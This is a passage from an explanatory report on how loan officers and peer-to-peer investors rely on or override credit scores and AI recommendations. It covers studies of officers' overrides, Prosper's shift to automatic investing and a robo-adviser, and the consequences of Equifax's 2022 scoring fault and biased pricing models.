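An officer may ask for a bank statement because she distrusts the AI or because something the applicant said in the interview doesn't match the report. She would also discover a missing debt or a merged credit file by checking the original documents. If officers asked mainly in doubtful cases, their requests would be correlated with poor results even when each request was sensible.

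The statistical evidence for aversion is also weak. When the researchers included all 12 features in one analysis, the penalty for document requests fell from 0.48 to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. Officers who requested documents were less likely to have a referred borrower or to have written about business prospects, family support or past troubles. Part of the original penalty may therefore reflect a lack of soft information. A better test would record whether the documents revealed a discrepancy and what the officer did next.

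The penalty for borrowers with other loans is much more robust, and it hardly changes when the analysis excludes loans that defaulted. But among borrowers who paid on time, a low contribution often means the officer lent less, relative to the AI's recommendation, than she did on other loans. A low contribution could therefore reflect caution about a heavily indebted borrower rather than distrust of the algorithm.

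The officers' own statements are more direct evidence of their attitudes. One told the researchers that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model". Chen and colleagues also suggest that some officers may change the AI's terms to show that the company still needs them. Officers at a bank with strict rules would find it harder to act on either motive. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees were reluctant to challenge their employer's guidelines, and HIIG's mortgage adviser made his exception only after a caseworker told him to. People in these accounts departed from a score when their employer had given them authority to, whether or not they trusted the score.

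### Are most lenders' overrides no better than random?

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of AI-assisted decisions in the United Kingdom, makes the much stronger claim that most "lender overrides" are either no better than random or systematically favour already advantaged groups. If this were true, it would be a serious argument against letting loan officers depart from a score.

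The study they cite, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions, in which a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and decides whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER, the judges were all in one US city and the data begin in October 2016.

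*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* develops a method for estimating how accurate judges' overrides of an algorithm are when outcomes are visible for only some defendants. Lenders face the same selective-labels problem, since a rejected applicant cannot default, just as a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The paper found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

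The findings on judges' discretion do not show how many recommendations lenders override. A loan officer can interview the applicant and set the loan's amount and price, and she may have a sales target, so her overrides could be better or worse than a judge's. If the judges favoured advantaged groups of defendants, that would not establish how loan officers treat borrowers.

Sargeant and colleagues use the claim to compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions. A lender could hide an uncertain score and let the officer decide alone, or show it with a warning. They prefer the warning on legal grounds, partly because applicants from groups with thin credit histories tend to get more uncertain scores. Hiding those scores would make these applicants depend more often on an officer's unaided judgement. That argument doesn't depend on most overrides being random, but it makes the quality of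 overrides especially important for these groups.

They also recommend that officers record why they agree or disagree with a prediction. The researchers needed the Chinese lender's written reasons to distinguish an officer who had learned about a family's support from one who merely felt optimistic.

### Why officers struggle with recorded facts

Loan officers who change an AI's terms without soft information are relying on their own reading of recorded facts. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tested how well officers at another large Chinese small-business lender interpret such facts. The lender gave them no algorithmic advice, so the study compares people with a machine but does not measure how much they rely on its advice.

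Liu had all the hard information that the officers saw between 2011 and 2015, which came to 70 items on each borrower. The lender assigned applications to officers at random and charged nearly everyone the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision after approval was how much to lend. Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. He then used its predictions to reassign the loan sizes the officers had chosen each month, giving the largest loans to the safest borrowers and the smallest to the riskiest. He capped each loan at the amount the borrower had requested.

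Suppose officers had lent ¥60,000, ¥50,000 and ¥40,000 to three borrowers, and the model rated the third as the safest and the first as the riskiest. Under the model's ranking, the third would get ¥60,000, the second would still get ¥50,000, and the first would get ¥40,000. The borrowers and the total lent would be the same, so any gain would come from ranking the borrowers' risk more accurately.

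The officers' loans earned a profit of 15.6%, and Liu estimates that the model's allocation would have earned 21.5%, which is 38% more. Nobody made the reassigned loans, so he estimated how a different loan size would affect repayment, using the fact that some officers tended to lend more than others to similar borrowers. The model also did better than the officers when he trained it only on earlier months, but only once it had about six months of data.

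A simple linear formula would have earned only 13.5%, less than the officers did. The model's advantage therefore came from finding combinations of facts that matter together. For instance, education might predict repayment well in one industry and poorly in another, and a linear formula misses this unless someone includes that combination.

Officers missed many of these combinations. Liu had 205 variables after splitting categories such as industry into separate yes-or-no variables. The model's predictions used 147 of them, while each officer's decisions reflected between 25 and 56. A linear formula accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in the officers' use of hard information, but only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions.

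Officers also gave too much weight to alarming figures, such as a sharp fall in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Liu classed a figure as alarming if it was in the worst 5% for all borrowers. These figures were a real warning sign, since about 28% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 16% of those who didn't. More experienced officers were no better at weighing them, and may have been worse.

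The same alarming figures also prompted officers to spend longer on an application, 77 minutes rather than 68, and to learn more from their phone calls and the photographs of the business. Liu measured this soft information by modeling how each officer used hard facts to set loan sizes, then taking the part of each loan size that the model could not predict. That part also reflects the officer's mood and inconsistency, but it predicted repayment, and did so more strongly when the application had an alarming figure.

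Officers differed greatly in this skill. The unexplained part of their decisions strongly predicted repayment for some officers and had no relation to it for others. The judges in the bail study also varied widely. A lender that gives every officer the same freedom to override may therefore be giving it to many who don't use it well.

These results suggest that it is hard to improve on the Chinese lender's AI using only bank statements and other recorded facts, but easier after a conversation with the applicant. They also suggest that an alarming figure is a good reason to call the applicant before deciding whether to cut the loan.

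### Changing the application instead of the score

Even a complete count of overrides would miss cases where staff influence a score by changing its inputs. Suppose the German bank's model gives an applicant a 16% risk of default, just above the 15% threshold for a red light. An employee raises her stated monthly income from €2,200 to €2,600, the estimate falls to 14%, and the light turns yellow. If the analyst then approves the loan, the bank records a borderline case and no override.

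Chen and colleagues describe a similar weakness at the small-business lender. Customer officers enter much of the information and may misrepresent an application to help someone with a poor credit record. Loan officers are supposed to visit them periodically to prevent this, but may travel less often to distant provinces. The researchers use this to explain the poorer results in remote areas, but their evidence is indirect. They did not observe any false entries, and remote customers may differ in other ways.

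If such entries occur, they can mislead both the AI and the officer who reviews its report. An officer who follows the AI's recommendation would then appear to have relied on it too much, although the mistake began with a colleague. This is another reason that asking to see the original bank statement may be sensible.

A lender could look for the problem by keeping every version of each application. Warning signs would include a change to the stated income soon after a failed score, or an unusual number of applications that barely meet a cut-off, like the car loans that clustered below the lender's 125% limit. Some changes would be honest corrections of typing errors, so the lender would need to check the documents before accusing anyone.

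### Officers' decisions as training data

Past lending decisions also affect the next version of a model, because a lender usually learns only how approved borrowers behave. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* examined this at an Asian platform whose loans averaged about $450. The platform's evaluators worked without AI and favoured women.

The researchers separated two kinds of bias. Belief-based bias, which came from the evaluators' assumptions about women as a group, faded as they saw how each returning borrower had repaid, but preference-based bias did not. The researchers then trained models on the platform's real loans and on simulated records without the evaluators' biases. They also had data from a period when the platform approved every applicant, so they could see how applicants whom evaluators would normally refuse repaid their loans.

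The researchers found that machine learning could reduce both kinds of bias even when the training data was biased. Removing the bias from the human decisions before training helped further.

One possible reason is that a model trained on repayment does not simply copy the evaluators' approvals. Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, 15% of men and 15% of women would default. Evaluators approve most of the women, who default at a rate of 14%, but only the most convincing men, who default at 8%. A model trained on the repayment of those loans would predict lower risk for men and favour them. If the lender instead trained the model to predict approvals, it would favour women, as the evaluators did. The effect of human bias on a model therefore depends on what the lender trains it to predict.

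Overrides can also supply evidence that a fully automated lender would not get. When officers in Zhejiang approved applicants whom the AI had rejected, the company learned whether those people repaid. It could use the results to correct the AI's mistaken rejections, but it would need to be careful because officers did not choose these applicants at random. A model might attribute good repayment to a recorded fact when the real reason was family support that only the officer knew about.

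Liu used this overlap between hard and soft information by training a model only on loans from the officers whose soft information best predicted repayment. It performed better than a model trained on all officers' loans, despite having far fewer examples. He attributes this to good officers' discoveries being partly related to recorded facts, which the model can learn to weight more heavily. A lender that kept only the officers with the best overall results might lose some of these officers, because an officer can be poor at reading accounts but very good at asking about them.

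## How investors on peer-to-peer platforms use grades and automated tools

Investors on a peer-to-peer platform risk their own money, unlike loan officers, who lend their employer's. On the earliest platforms, investors judged each borrower and set the interest rate. Within about ten years, most of the money came from investors who accepted nearly every loan the platform's software offered them.

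### From auctions to automatic investing

Prosper, the first US platform, began with auctions. A borrower asked for up to $25,000 and stated the highest interest rate she would pay, often adding a photograph and an explanation of why she needed the money. Investors bid $50 or more at the lowest rate they would accept. If she wanted $1,000 and received bids of $400 at 10%, $600 at 12% and $500 at 15%, the two lowest bidders would fund the loan and she would pay both of them 12%. Prosper showed investors a credit category based on a credit bureau's score, but the investors decided whom to fund and at what rate.

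Prosper ended its auctions in December 2010 and began to set interest rates itself. Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016), in *Screening Peers Softly*, attribute the change to closer regulation after the financial crisis and to competition from platforms such as LendingClub, which set its own rates. After the change, investors could accept or decline a loan but not change its interest rate.

In 2013 Prosper adopted a new credit model and opened separate pools for institutions such as investment funds. In the "passive" pool, an institution stated broad criteria and the software bought whole loans for it. Ordinary investors could also have Prosper pick loans for them.

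Balyuk and Davydenko (2023), in *Reintermediation in FinTech*, traced the results through about 1.5 million Prosper applications. These figures cover 2013 to 2019:

| Investors | Share of the money | Share of offered loans they agreed to fund |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passive institutions | 75.9% | 99.6% |
| Active institutions | 15.9% | 90.6% |
| Individuals | 8.2% | 91.8% |

Investors overall turned down only 1.4% of the loans on offer, while Prosper cancelled 24.4%, often because it could not verify what the borrower had stated. When Prosper still used auctions, investors funded fewer than 30% of listings. Many individual investors also seem to have stopped choosing loans themselves. Among the smallest loans open to them, the share that filled within three minutes of a listing time rose from under 2% in 2011 to 48% in 2019, which suggests that software was buying them.

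Interest rates rose when the auctions ended, which may have made the loans more attractive to investors. Trust in the platform may therefore not explain the whole increase in funding.

When LendingClub left the retail market at the end of 2020, it was buying Radius Bank, which would let it fund loans from customers' deposits.

### How well the bidders judged borrowers

Iyer and colleagues used Prosper's auctions to study how well amateurs can judge credit risk. They examined 194,033 listings from February 2007 to October 2008. Investors funded 17,212 of them, and 30.6% of those borrowers defaulted. Bidders saw only a borrower's credit category, which usually covered a range of 40 points, but the researchers also had the exact score. They tested whether the exact score or the interest rate set by the bidding better predicted default.

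The table shows how often each measure would rank a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Measure of risk | Correct rankings |
|---|---:|
| Exact credit score | 62.5% |
| Interest rate set by bidders | 68.2% |
| Statistical model using the score and standard financial facts | 71.0% |
| The same model with other recorded details from the listing | 71.4% |

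Iyer and colleagues describe the bidders as 45% more accurate than the score. That percentage compares how much each beat guessing, which was 18.2 points for the bidders and 12.5 for the score, a difference of 5.7 points.

Bidders used financial facts such as recent missed payments, but they also learned from less usual information, such as the highest interest rate a borrower said she would pay. Setting a low maximum might leave her without a loan, a risk she can more easily take if she can get credit elsewhere. Soft and unusual information mattered relatively more for borrowers with poor credit.

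These results are for investors as a group, and a typical loan had 60 successful bidders. One bidder might be too impressed by a photograph and another too suspicious of it, and their errors could cancel out. An investor choosing alone might have done much worse. The comparison also covers only the 9% of listings that investors funded, so it cannot show how well they judged the rest.

The statistical model outperformed the bidders partly because the researchers built it with repayment records from the same period as the loans being assessed. When they built it using only earlier loans, the bidders' improvement over guessing was 93% as large as the model's.

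Prosper's own risk estimates later ranked 66.2% of pairs correctly on loans funded by passive investors between 2013 and 2018. Bidders had ranked 68.2% correctly on the earlier auction loans, but those loans had different borrowers and had run through a recession, so the figures are not enough to tell whether bidders judged risk better than Prosper. On the later loans, Prosper's estimates were more accurate than a conventional credit score grouped into bands, which ranked 61.2% of pairs correctly.

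### Faster investors and leftover loans

Some investors had their own software for choosing loans. On 11 March 2013, Prosper upgraded the connection these programs used to read listings and place orders, making it faster and adding about 460 facts to the data it supplied. In *How Does Algorithmic Trading Influence Investor Participation in Peer-to-Peer Online Lending Markets?*, Wang and Overby compared loans from February and March of that year.

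They sorted each month's loans by how quickly investors had funded them. Before the upgrade, loans in the fastest fifth took a little over an hour to fund on average and had about 40 investors each. After the upgrade, funding time for the fastest fifth fell by 96% and the number of investors per loan by 94%, relative to the slowest fifth. By the end of March, about 10% of all loans filled within a minute, which leaves a person little time to read the listing.

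Ordinary investors were losing access to the better loans. In 2013 the fastest fifth earned about 1.5 percentage points more per year than the slowest fifth and had a default rate 2.8 points lower. The upgrade did not detectably widen this gap, so investors with software seem to have gained mainly by reaching good loans first.

Wang and Overby could not see who used software, so they treated an average stake below $100 as a sign that a loan had gone to small investors. These loans earned about 1 point less than others before the upgrade and about 2 points less afterwards. When they used the number of investors to identify small investors' loans instead, the gap did not widen significantly after the upgrade.

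The slowest fifth is an imperfect comparison group, since a loan may be slow because the software passed it over. Still, small investors did not run out of loans. A listing's chance of attracting enough money rose by 3.4 percentage points after the upgrade, although other changes at Prosper could have contributed.

Competition among investors can make an accurate grade misleading. Suppose 100 loans have the same grade and 10 will default, as the platform predicts. Investors with better software quickly buy 50 of them, of which three default. Seven of the other 50 default, so investors who choose among them by grade expect a default rate of 10% and get 14%. Laboratory tasks built on LendingClub data don't capture this effect because no rival can take a loan away from a participant.

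Prosper later reduced the problem by randomly assigning new applications to its investor pools. Balyuk and Davydenko found no significant difference between the average returns of active and passive institutions. Individual investors could still receive loans that institutions had rejected, but Prosper labelled these loans so that individuals could avoid them.

### Turning a robo-adviser on and off

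A robo-adviser is a program that chooses investments to suit a client's budget and appetite for risk. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied one that an unnamed large peer-to-peer company introduced in April 2015. It estimated each loan's risk with machine learning, then chose and bought a mix of loans. The service was free, and investors could switch it off at any time. The data run from January 2015 to June 2016 and cover 4,374 randomly selected investors, 63% of whom used the robo-adviser at least once.

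Investors who had suffered more defaults were less likely to try the platform's robo-adviser. Those with twice as many past defaults had about 29% lower odds of using it within three months. (Ge and colleagues attribute a 38.5% drop to a 1% rise in defaults, but their model uses logarithms, so that drop corresponds to about 2.7 times as many defaults.) An investor's average return made no detectable difference. These results could have explanations other than algorithm aversion. Defaults may be more memorable than average returns, or they may have made investors wary of the whole platform, including its robo-adviser.

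Investors who used the robo-adviser changed how much they relied on it in response to the previous month's defaults. When defaults among the robo-adviser's loans doubled, investors cut its share of their loans by about 1 percentage point the next month. When defaults doubled among the loans they had picked themselves, they raised its share by about 1.8 points. The difference between the two reactions could be due to chance, but there is no sign that investors reacted more strongly to defaults among the algorithm's loans than among their own picks.

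The second reaction can be consistent with the finding about who tried the service, because that finding comes from comparing different people, while the reaction comes from following the same people from month to month. A cautious investor might avoid the robo-adviser for longer than others do and still turn to it after she has a bad month.

Ge and colleagues compared the fifth of investors whose use of the automated tool varied most with the fifth whose use varied least, matching people with similar investments and backgrounds. Among the 134 investors they could match, those whose use varied least earned 4.9% on finished loans, while those whose use varied most earned 4.2%. The researchers conclude that frequent intervention harms performance and that investors may do better to leave lending decisions to the algorithm.

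### Why the switching may not have caused the losses

Investors chose whether and when to use the robo-adviser, so those who switched often may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their returns. For example, they may have known less about finance, which Ge and colleagues could not observe. Matching investors by age, experience and size of investment does not remove such differences.

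Another problem is that the researchers found that defaults lead people to change how they use the robo-adviser. Unlucky investors will therefore tend to switch it on and off more, even if switching does no harm. Suppose the robo-adviser buys a woman several loans in March and three default in June. She switches it off in July and on again in September. Her record for the year shows a poor return and a lot of switching, but the losses came before the switching.

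The same analysis found lower returns among investors who gave the robo-adviser a larger share of their loans. That may be self-selection too, but it weakens the case for leaving everything to the algorithm. The platform could get firmer evidence from a trial that made a random half of its users wait, say, 60 days before a change took effect.

Switching a robo-adviser on or off each month in response to defaults may not help investors. It chose the loans that default this month some time ago, and an investor who switches it off still owns the other loans it bought. A few defaults are also weak evidence of how good its future choices will be.

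### Automation bias or a reasonable saving of effort

Letting a platform's software buy loans unchecked looks like automation bias, but it may also be a sensible use of time. Checking is worthwhile when

amount invested × expected improvement in return > time spent × value of that time

Suppose three minutes of reading about each loan would help an investor avoid a total loss on one loan in 50. The reading would be worth 50 cents on a $25 stake, or $10 an hour, and $240 on a whole loan of $12,000. A small investor can reasonably skip it. Institutions have more reason to check, yet they supplied most of the passive money. Active institutions earned no more on average, so the passive ones apparently lost little by not checking.

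Prosper's model ignored where borrowers lived. Balyuk and Davydenko found that when natural disasters struck, active investors avoided loans in the affected areas but passive investors did not. The passive investors' behavior resembles an error of omission, although someone who had weighed the effort of checking might also accept a few such losses.

Passive investors did respond to a public warning. In February 2016 Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warned that it might downgrade securities backed by older Prosper loans. Over about the next five months, passive institutions cut their funding by 63% relative to individuals, while active institutions' funding hardly changed on the same measure. This fits the effort-saving explanation, because watching for public warnings takes less work than reading loan files. The warning was a poor guide in this case, since Moody's withdrew it in July without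 downgrading anything, and passive investors had no analysis of their own with which to judge how much it mattered.

Investors might accept nearly every loan because of automation bias or because they are saving effort, so high funding rates cannot show which explanation is right. A platform could test this by adding a prominent warning to randomly chosen listings, such as a note that it had not verified the borrower's income, and by varying how much money was at stake. People who are saving effort should look more closely when a warning is easy to notice or when they have more to lose. If investors accepted the flagged loans just as readily, even with large stakes, automation bias would be the better explanation. The platform would also need to ask investors how accurate they thought the grades were, because someone who overestimates the grades' accuracy may check too little without being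 careless.

### When the platform earns fees on volume

Investors who stop checking loans themselves depend on a company whose incentives differ from theirs. Prosper earns fees on the loans it arranges and keeps no stake in them. LendingClub invested in only 0.16% of its loans by value between 2007 and 2019. Prosper recovered about 1.6% of the money on loans it wrote off between July 2009 and December 2014, and its collection fees took 17% to 40% of that amount.

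Suppose a platform charges a 5% fee on a $10,000 loan to a borrower with a 30% chance of default. Investors gain $1,500 if the borrower repays and lose $6,000 if not, so their expected loss is $750 (0.7 × 1,500 − 0.3 × 6,000 = −750). The platform earns $500 either way. If 400 people have put in $25 each, the expected loss is less than $2 per person, so none of them has much reason to investigate.

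A platform that did this often would risk losing its investors. New lending on Prosper fell by 83% in the four months after the Moody's warning, and the company responded by raising interest rates and making its credit model more cautious. Balyuk and Davydenko argue that active investors help maintain the platform's standards because they study the loan data and fund fewer new loans when defaults rise. If so, passive investors benefit from the checks that active investors carry out. The 2016 episode is good evidence that active investors can steady the market in a crisis, but it cannot show that Prosper would have lowered its standards without them.

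Active institutions' share of funding on Prosper fell from 21.8% in 2014–2015 to 7.2% in 2018–2019, while the share of applications that Prosper cancelled fell from 31.3% to 13.5%. Balyuk and Davydenko note that Prosper may have become less careful, or may have priced risk well enough to cancel fewer applications. Its estimates became better at ranking borrowers, which favours the second explanation. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of all of them. If a platform predicted losses of 6% and investors lost 9%, the grades could still be in the right order while the loans in every grade paid too little interest. To detect this, an investor would need to compare predicted and actual losses for each year's loans, which takes far less time than reading individual listings.

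## What happens to borrowers and lenders when the score is wrong

An investor with thousands of loans can compare the platform's predicted losses with her actual ones, but a loan officer has only the application in front of her. Whether the officer can tell that the score is wrong depends on how the error arose.

A score is wrong if it is based on incorrect information or a faulty calculation, or if similar borrowers default much more or less often than the model predicts. A single default does not make a score wrong.

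| Source of error | Who could notice it | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data in the credit file | The applicant, or a reviewer who compares the file with original documents | The false entry, and perhaps a document that contradicts it |
| A fault in computing the score | The credit bureau, or a lender that compares scores from several sources | A correct file, and an odd score if the fault is large |
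| A model that misjudges a group | Someone who compares predictions with results over thousands of loans | Nothing unusual in any one file |
| A model that fails when conditions change | Someone who tracks recent defaults, or staff who notice that applicants have changed | Nothing unusual in any one file, but perhaps a new pattern across many |

### Wrong data in the credit file

A reviewer is most likely to catch a wrong score when the error is a false entry, such as a default by someone with the same name whose file was merged with the applicant's, because the applicant may have documents that disprove it.

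In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their files at the three national credit bureaus with an expert's help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error. After disputing errors, 13% of all participants saw a change in a credit score, and about 5% moved into a better risk tier, which could have gotten them a cheaper car loan. The researchers invited people at random, but those who agreed to take part may have differed from those who declined.

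Later figures are higher and less reliable. When the consumer organisations Consumer Reports and WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit files in 2024, 44% found a mistake. People who already suspect a mistake have more reason to volunteer, so the share among all consumers is probably lower.

A consumer who finds an error may struggle to get it corrected. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, handles about 765,000 disputes a month. In an enforcement order, *Consent Order* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Equifax usually forwards a dispute to the company that supplied the information, with one or two numeric codes describing the problem. The supplier replies with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the reply without review, even if the consumer's documents cast doubt on it. It sometimes disregarded credible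 documents because they showed only part of an account number. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

The CFPB calls this "excessive deference" to banks and debt collectors, in an almost entirely automated process. It is not evidence of how loan officers treat scores. Because of it, though, an applicant may have disputed an entry with good evidence and still have it in her file when she applies for a loan.

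A loan officer could spot some errors from the credit file alone. In March 2022 a coding mistake at Equifax duplicated disputed collection accounts (debts that a creditor has passed to a collector) in 46,400 files. A loan officer might notice two entries for the same debt, but only by reading the file and not just the score. Equifax corrected the code in April, but the CFPB found that the company took until at least November to remove the duplicates.

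ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $2.2 million settlement over duplicate collection accounts* reports that Equifax sent letters about the duplicates to 37,651 people. To claim money, they must certify that Equifax sent a third party a report containing a duplicate, or that a lender refused them credit partly because of one. Because either is enough, a payment doesn't prove that someone was refused a loan because of a duplicate.

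### How a wrong date changed millions of scores

A separate Equifax fault that month left the files intact but changed the scores. One of the company's servers turned each file into attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of recent credit applications, which scoring models used to calculate a score. On 17 March 2022 Equifax put test code on the live server, which then calculated some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one.

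If the fixed date were a year in the past, a woman who opened her first account three years ago would appear to have had it for only two. Her score would be wrong even though the scoring formula worked as designed.

Equifax began investigating the fault on 22 March, fixed part of it on 6 April and finished fixing it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company. The fault therefore lasted 22 days, including 17 after the investigation began.

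National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cites an unnamed person in the credit-resale business who said that lenders first heard about the errors around 20 May, six weeks after the repair. Some may have heard sooner, since Equifax's chief executive told investors in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks.

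Most of the errors were small. The same unnamed source said that the fault had changed about 12% of the mortgage scores the server produced, and fewer than 1% had moved by more than 20 points. The CFPB reports that, across all kinds of credit, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

Equifax (2022) said in a public statement that fewer than 300,000 people had a score shift of at least 25 points, a count that includes increases. If it covers the same people as the CFPB's figure, up to about 160,000 may have received scores at least 25 points too high. Regulators focused on scores that were too low, but scores that were too high could have led lenders to approve loans they would otherwise have refused, or to charge too little for them.

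An error in a credit score changes an approval decision only if it moves the applicant across the lender's cut-off. If a lender refuses everyone below 680, a score that is 10 points too low changes the decision for an applicant whose correct score is 685, but not for one whose correct score is 740. The error can still raise the second applicant's interest rate if the lender prices loans by score band.

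### What lenders did with the scores

Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter to the lenders that sell it mortgages, did not require them to obtain new credit reports or reconsider their underwriting decisions. A loan that had qualified with the wrong score remained eligible even if the corrected score was below the minimum. Fannie Mae used corrected scores to recalculate the price adjustments it applies to loans.

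These rules meant lenders did not have to buy back mortgages because of Equifax's mistake. They also let lenders correct a loan's price without having a person review the application again. The letter covered loans that lenders had made, so it did not help applicants they had refused.

Russell reports in *Credit Rating Agency Pays $725K Penalty* that Equifax notified lenders and insurers that summer and offered to cover the cost of correcting customers' rates. Dozens of these companies compensated customers. These payments are stronger evidence of harm than a list of changed scores because they show that companies found customers who had paid too much. Russell does not report how many customers received compensation or how much they got.

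There is less evidence about refusals. Equifax said that initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people with changed scores might have received a different credit decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Equifax Says Consumer Credit Scores Changed by Computer Error* (2022). One plaintiff, Nydia Jenkins of Florida, alleged that she lost a car loan because of a 130-point error and that the replacement loan was $150 a month more expensive, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Florida Woman’s Lawsuit Says Equifax Error Made Loan Pricier*. Over a five-year loan, the extra payments would total $9,000.

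Pennsylvania later obtained $485,000 from Equifax in 2024. New York announced a $725,000 settlement, and the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty in 2025 that also covered the handling of disputes. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action while denying that it broke the law (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026). A federal judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026).

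The class action covers about four million people, compared with 600,000 in the CFPB's count, because it includes anyone whose altered score or attribute reached a third party in a transaction Equifax identified. People with valid claims will receive equal shares, which the plaintiffs estimate at $95 to $280, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28*. The settlement is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since someone who lost a loan will get the same payment as someone whose score hardly moved. The court has scheduled a final hearing for 22 January 2027.

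### Could a loan officer have noticed?

A loan officer probably would not have noticed most of the wrong scores. A fall of 10 points looks like ordinary variation, and an officer cannot recalculate a score by hand. The credit report beside the score would have looked normal because, according to Equifax, the fault changed nothing in the reports.

A 130-point error should be easier to notice if the lender has other scores for comparison. US mortgage lenders commonly get a score from each of the three credit bureaus and use the middle one. If an applicant's scores should be 738, 740 and 742, but the 740 is reported as 610, the middle score falls only to 738. The loan officer can also see that one score is far below the other two. A car lender that buys a single score has neither protection, although its staff might wonder why someone with a long, clean record scored so badly.

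Neither the regulators' accounts nor the statements by Equifax and Fannie Mae describe a loan officer questioning a score. The Pennsylvania settlement does not explain what prompted Equifax's investigation on 22 March. It could have been a lender's complaint or an alarm in the company's own systems. New York's settlement requires Equifax to check customers' incident reports at least weekly, but this would help only if someone at a lender notices a strange score and reports it.

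### A model that misjudges a group

A model can overestimate one group's risk and underestimate another's even when its data are accurate and its code is correct. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019.

One study compared a lender's profit on different groups of borrowers, because default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a risk below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender has estimated everyone's risk correctly. But if the lender also sets interest rates to match risk, its average return should be similar for both groups.

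The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, the monthly rate *m* that satisfies

amount lent = Σ (payment in month t) / (1 + m)^t

and converted it to a yearly rate. Loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. On $10,000 outstanding for a year, the gap between women and men is worth about $80 to the lender.

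The lender's higher target returns on riskier loans cannot explain the gaps. Men and Black borrowers were among the groups with the highest target returns and the largest losses, so their loans should have earned slightly more. The gaps remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, so differences in how people shop for loans seem an unlikely cause.

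A better explanation is that the model's risk estimates were wrong. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same facts about applicants, leaving out race and gender as the law requires. Their model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

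The audit is limited because the platform inferred race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, which can obscure differences between groups. The audit also tests prices only for people who received loans, so it cannot show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone.

When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its predictions matched each group's default rate. But its ability to rank borrowers barely improved. It rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 66.7% of the time, up from 66.5%. A lender that monitored only ranking accuracy would have missed the original model's mismatch with group default rates.

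A loan officer would have missed the error too, because if the model puts a woman's risk at 13% when it should be 12%, nothing in her file shows the difference. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment at least knew whether their AI could lead them to discriminate. An officer who assumed that the model overestimated Black applicants' risk, and offered them lower rates, would have made this platform's pricing errors larger. US fair-lending law also prohibits lenders from using race or gender to correct the estimates.

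The platform approved and priced its loans without human intervention. The audit is therefore good evidence that women paid too much for their level of risk, but it can't show whether human reviewers defer to a score. Black borrowers paid less than their risk implied, but that is a mixed benefit if it encouraged some to take loans they could not repay.

### Scores that are imprecise for people with thin files

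A model can be accurate on average for a group and still distinguish poorly between its members. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that US credit scores are less precise for low-income and minority applicants. They traced this mainly to thin credit files, which contain few accounts or a short history, and much less to the design of the scoring models.

A lender might have 1,000 applicants with thin files. Half have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk, but their files look the same, so the model gives everyone 15%, which is the correct average for the group. With the earlier figures of a 100 gain on a repaid loan and a 600 loss on a default, the lender breaks even at a risk of 14.3%, so it refuses them all. With fuller files, it could have approved the 500 safer applicants and earned an average of 65 on each, or 32,500 in total.

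Imprecise scores can also produce false approvals. If the group's average risk were 13%, the lender would approve everyone in the group, including the riskiest members. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates between disadvantaged applicants and others. The estimate comes from an economic model of the mortgage market, and no lender has tested it.

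A reviewer can spot a thin file more easily than a misjudged group. She can ask for rent receipts or bank statements, which may move her estimate of the applicant's risk well away from 15%. The trade-credit trial suggests that this kind of checking can be worthwhile. If she has no time to ask, knowing that the score is imprecise won't help her much.

### A model that fails when conditions change

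A model built on past borrowers can make inaccurate predictions when new borrowers, or the people who select them, behave differently. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig described one such failure in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (2015), using US mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 to subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. During those years, lenders sold a growing share of these loans to investors.

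The investors who bought the loans saw some facts about each one, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price, but not what a loan officer might have learned in conversation. Because investors would not pay for this soft information, lenders had less reason to collect it, and they came to set interest rates on the reported facts alone.

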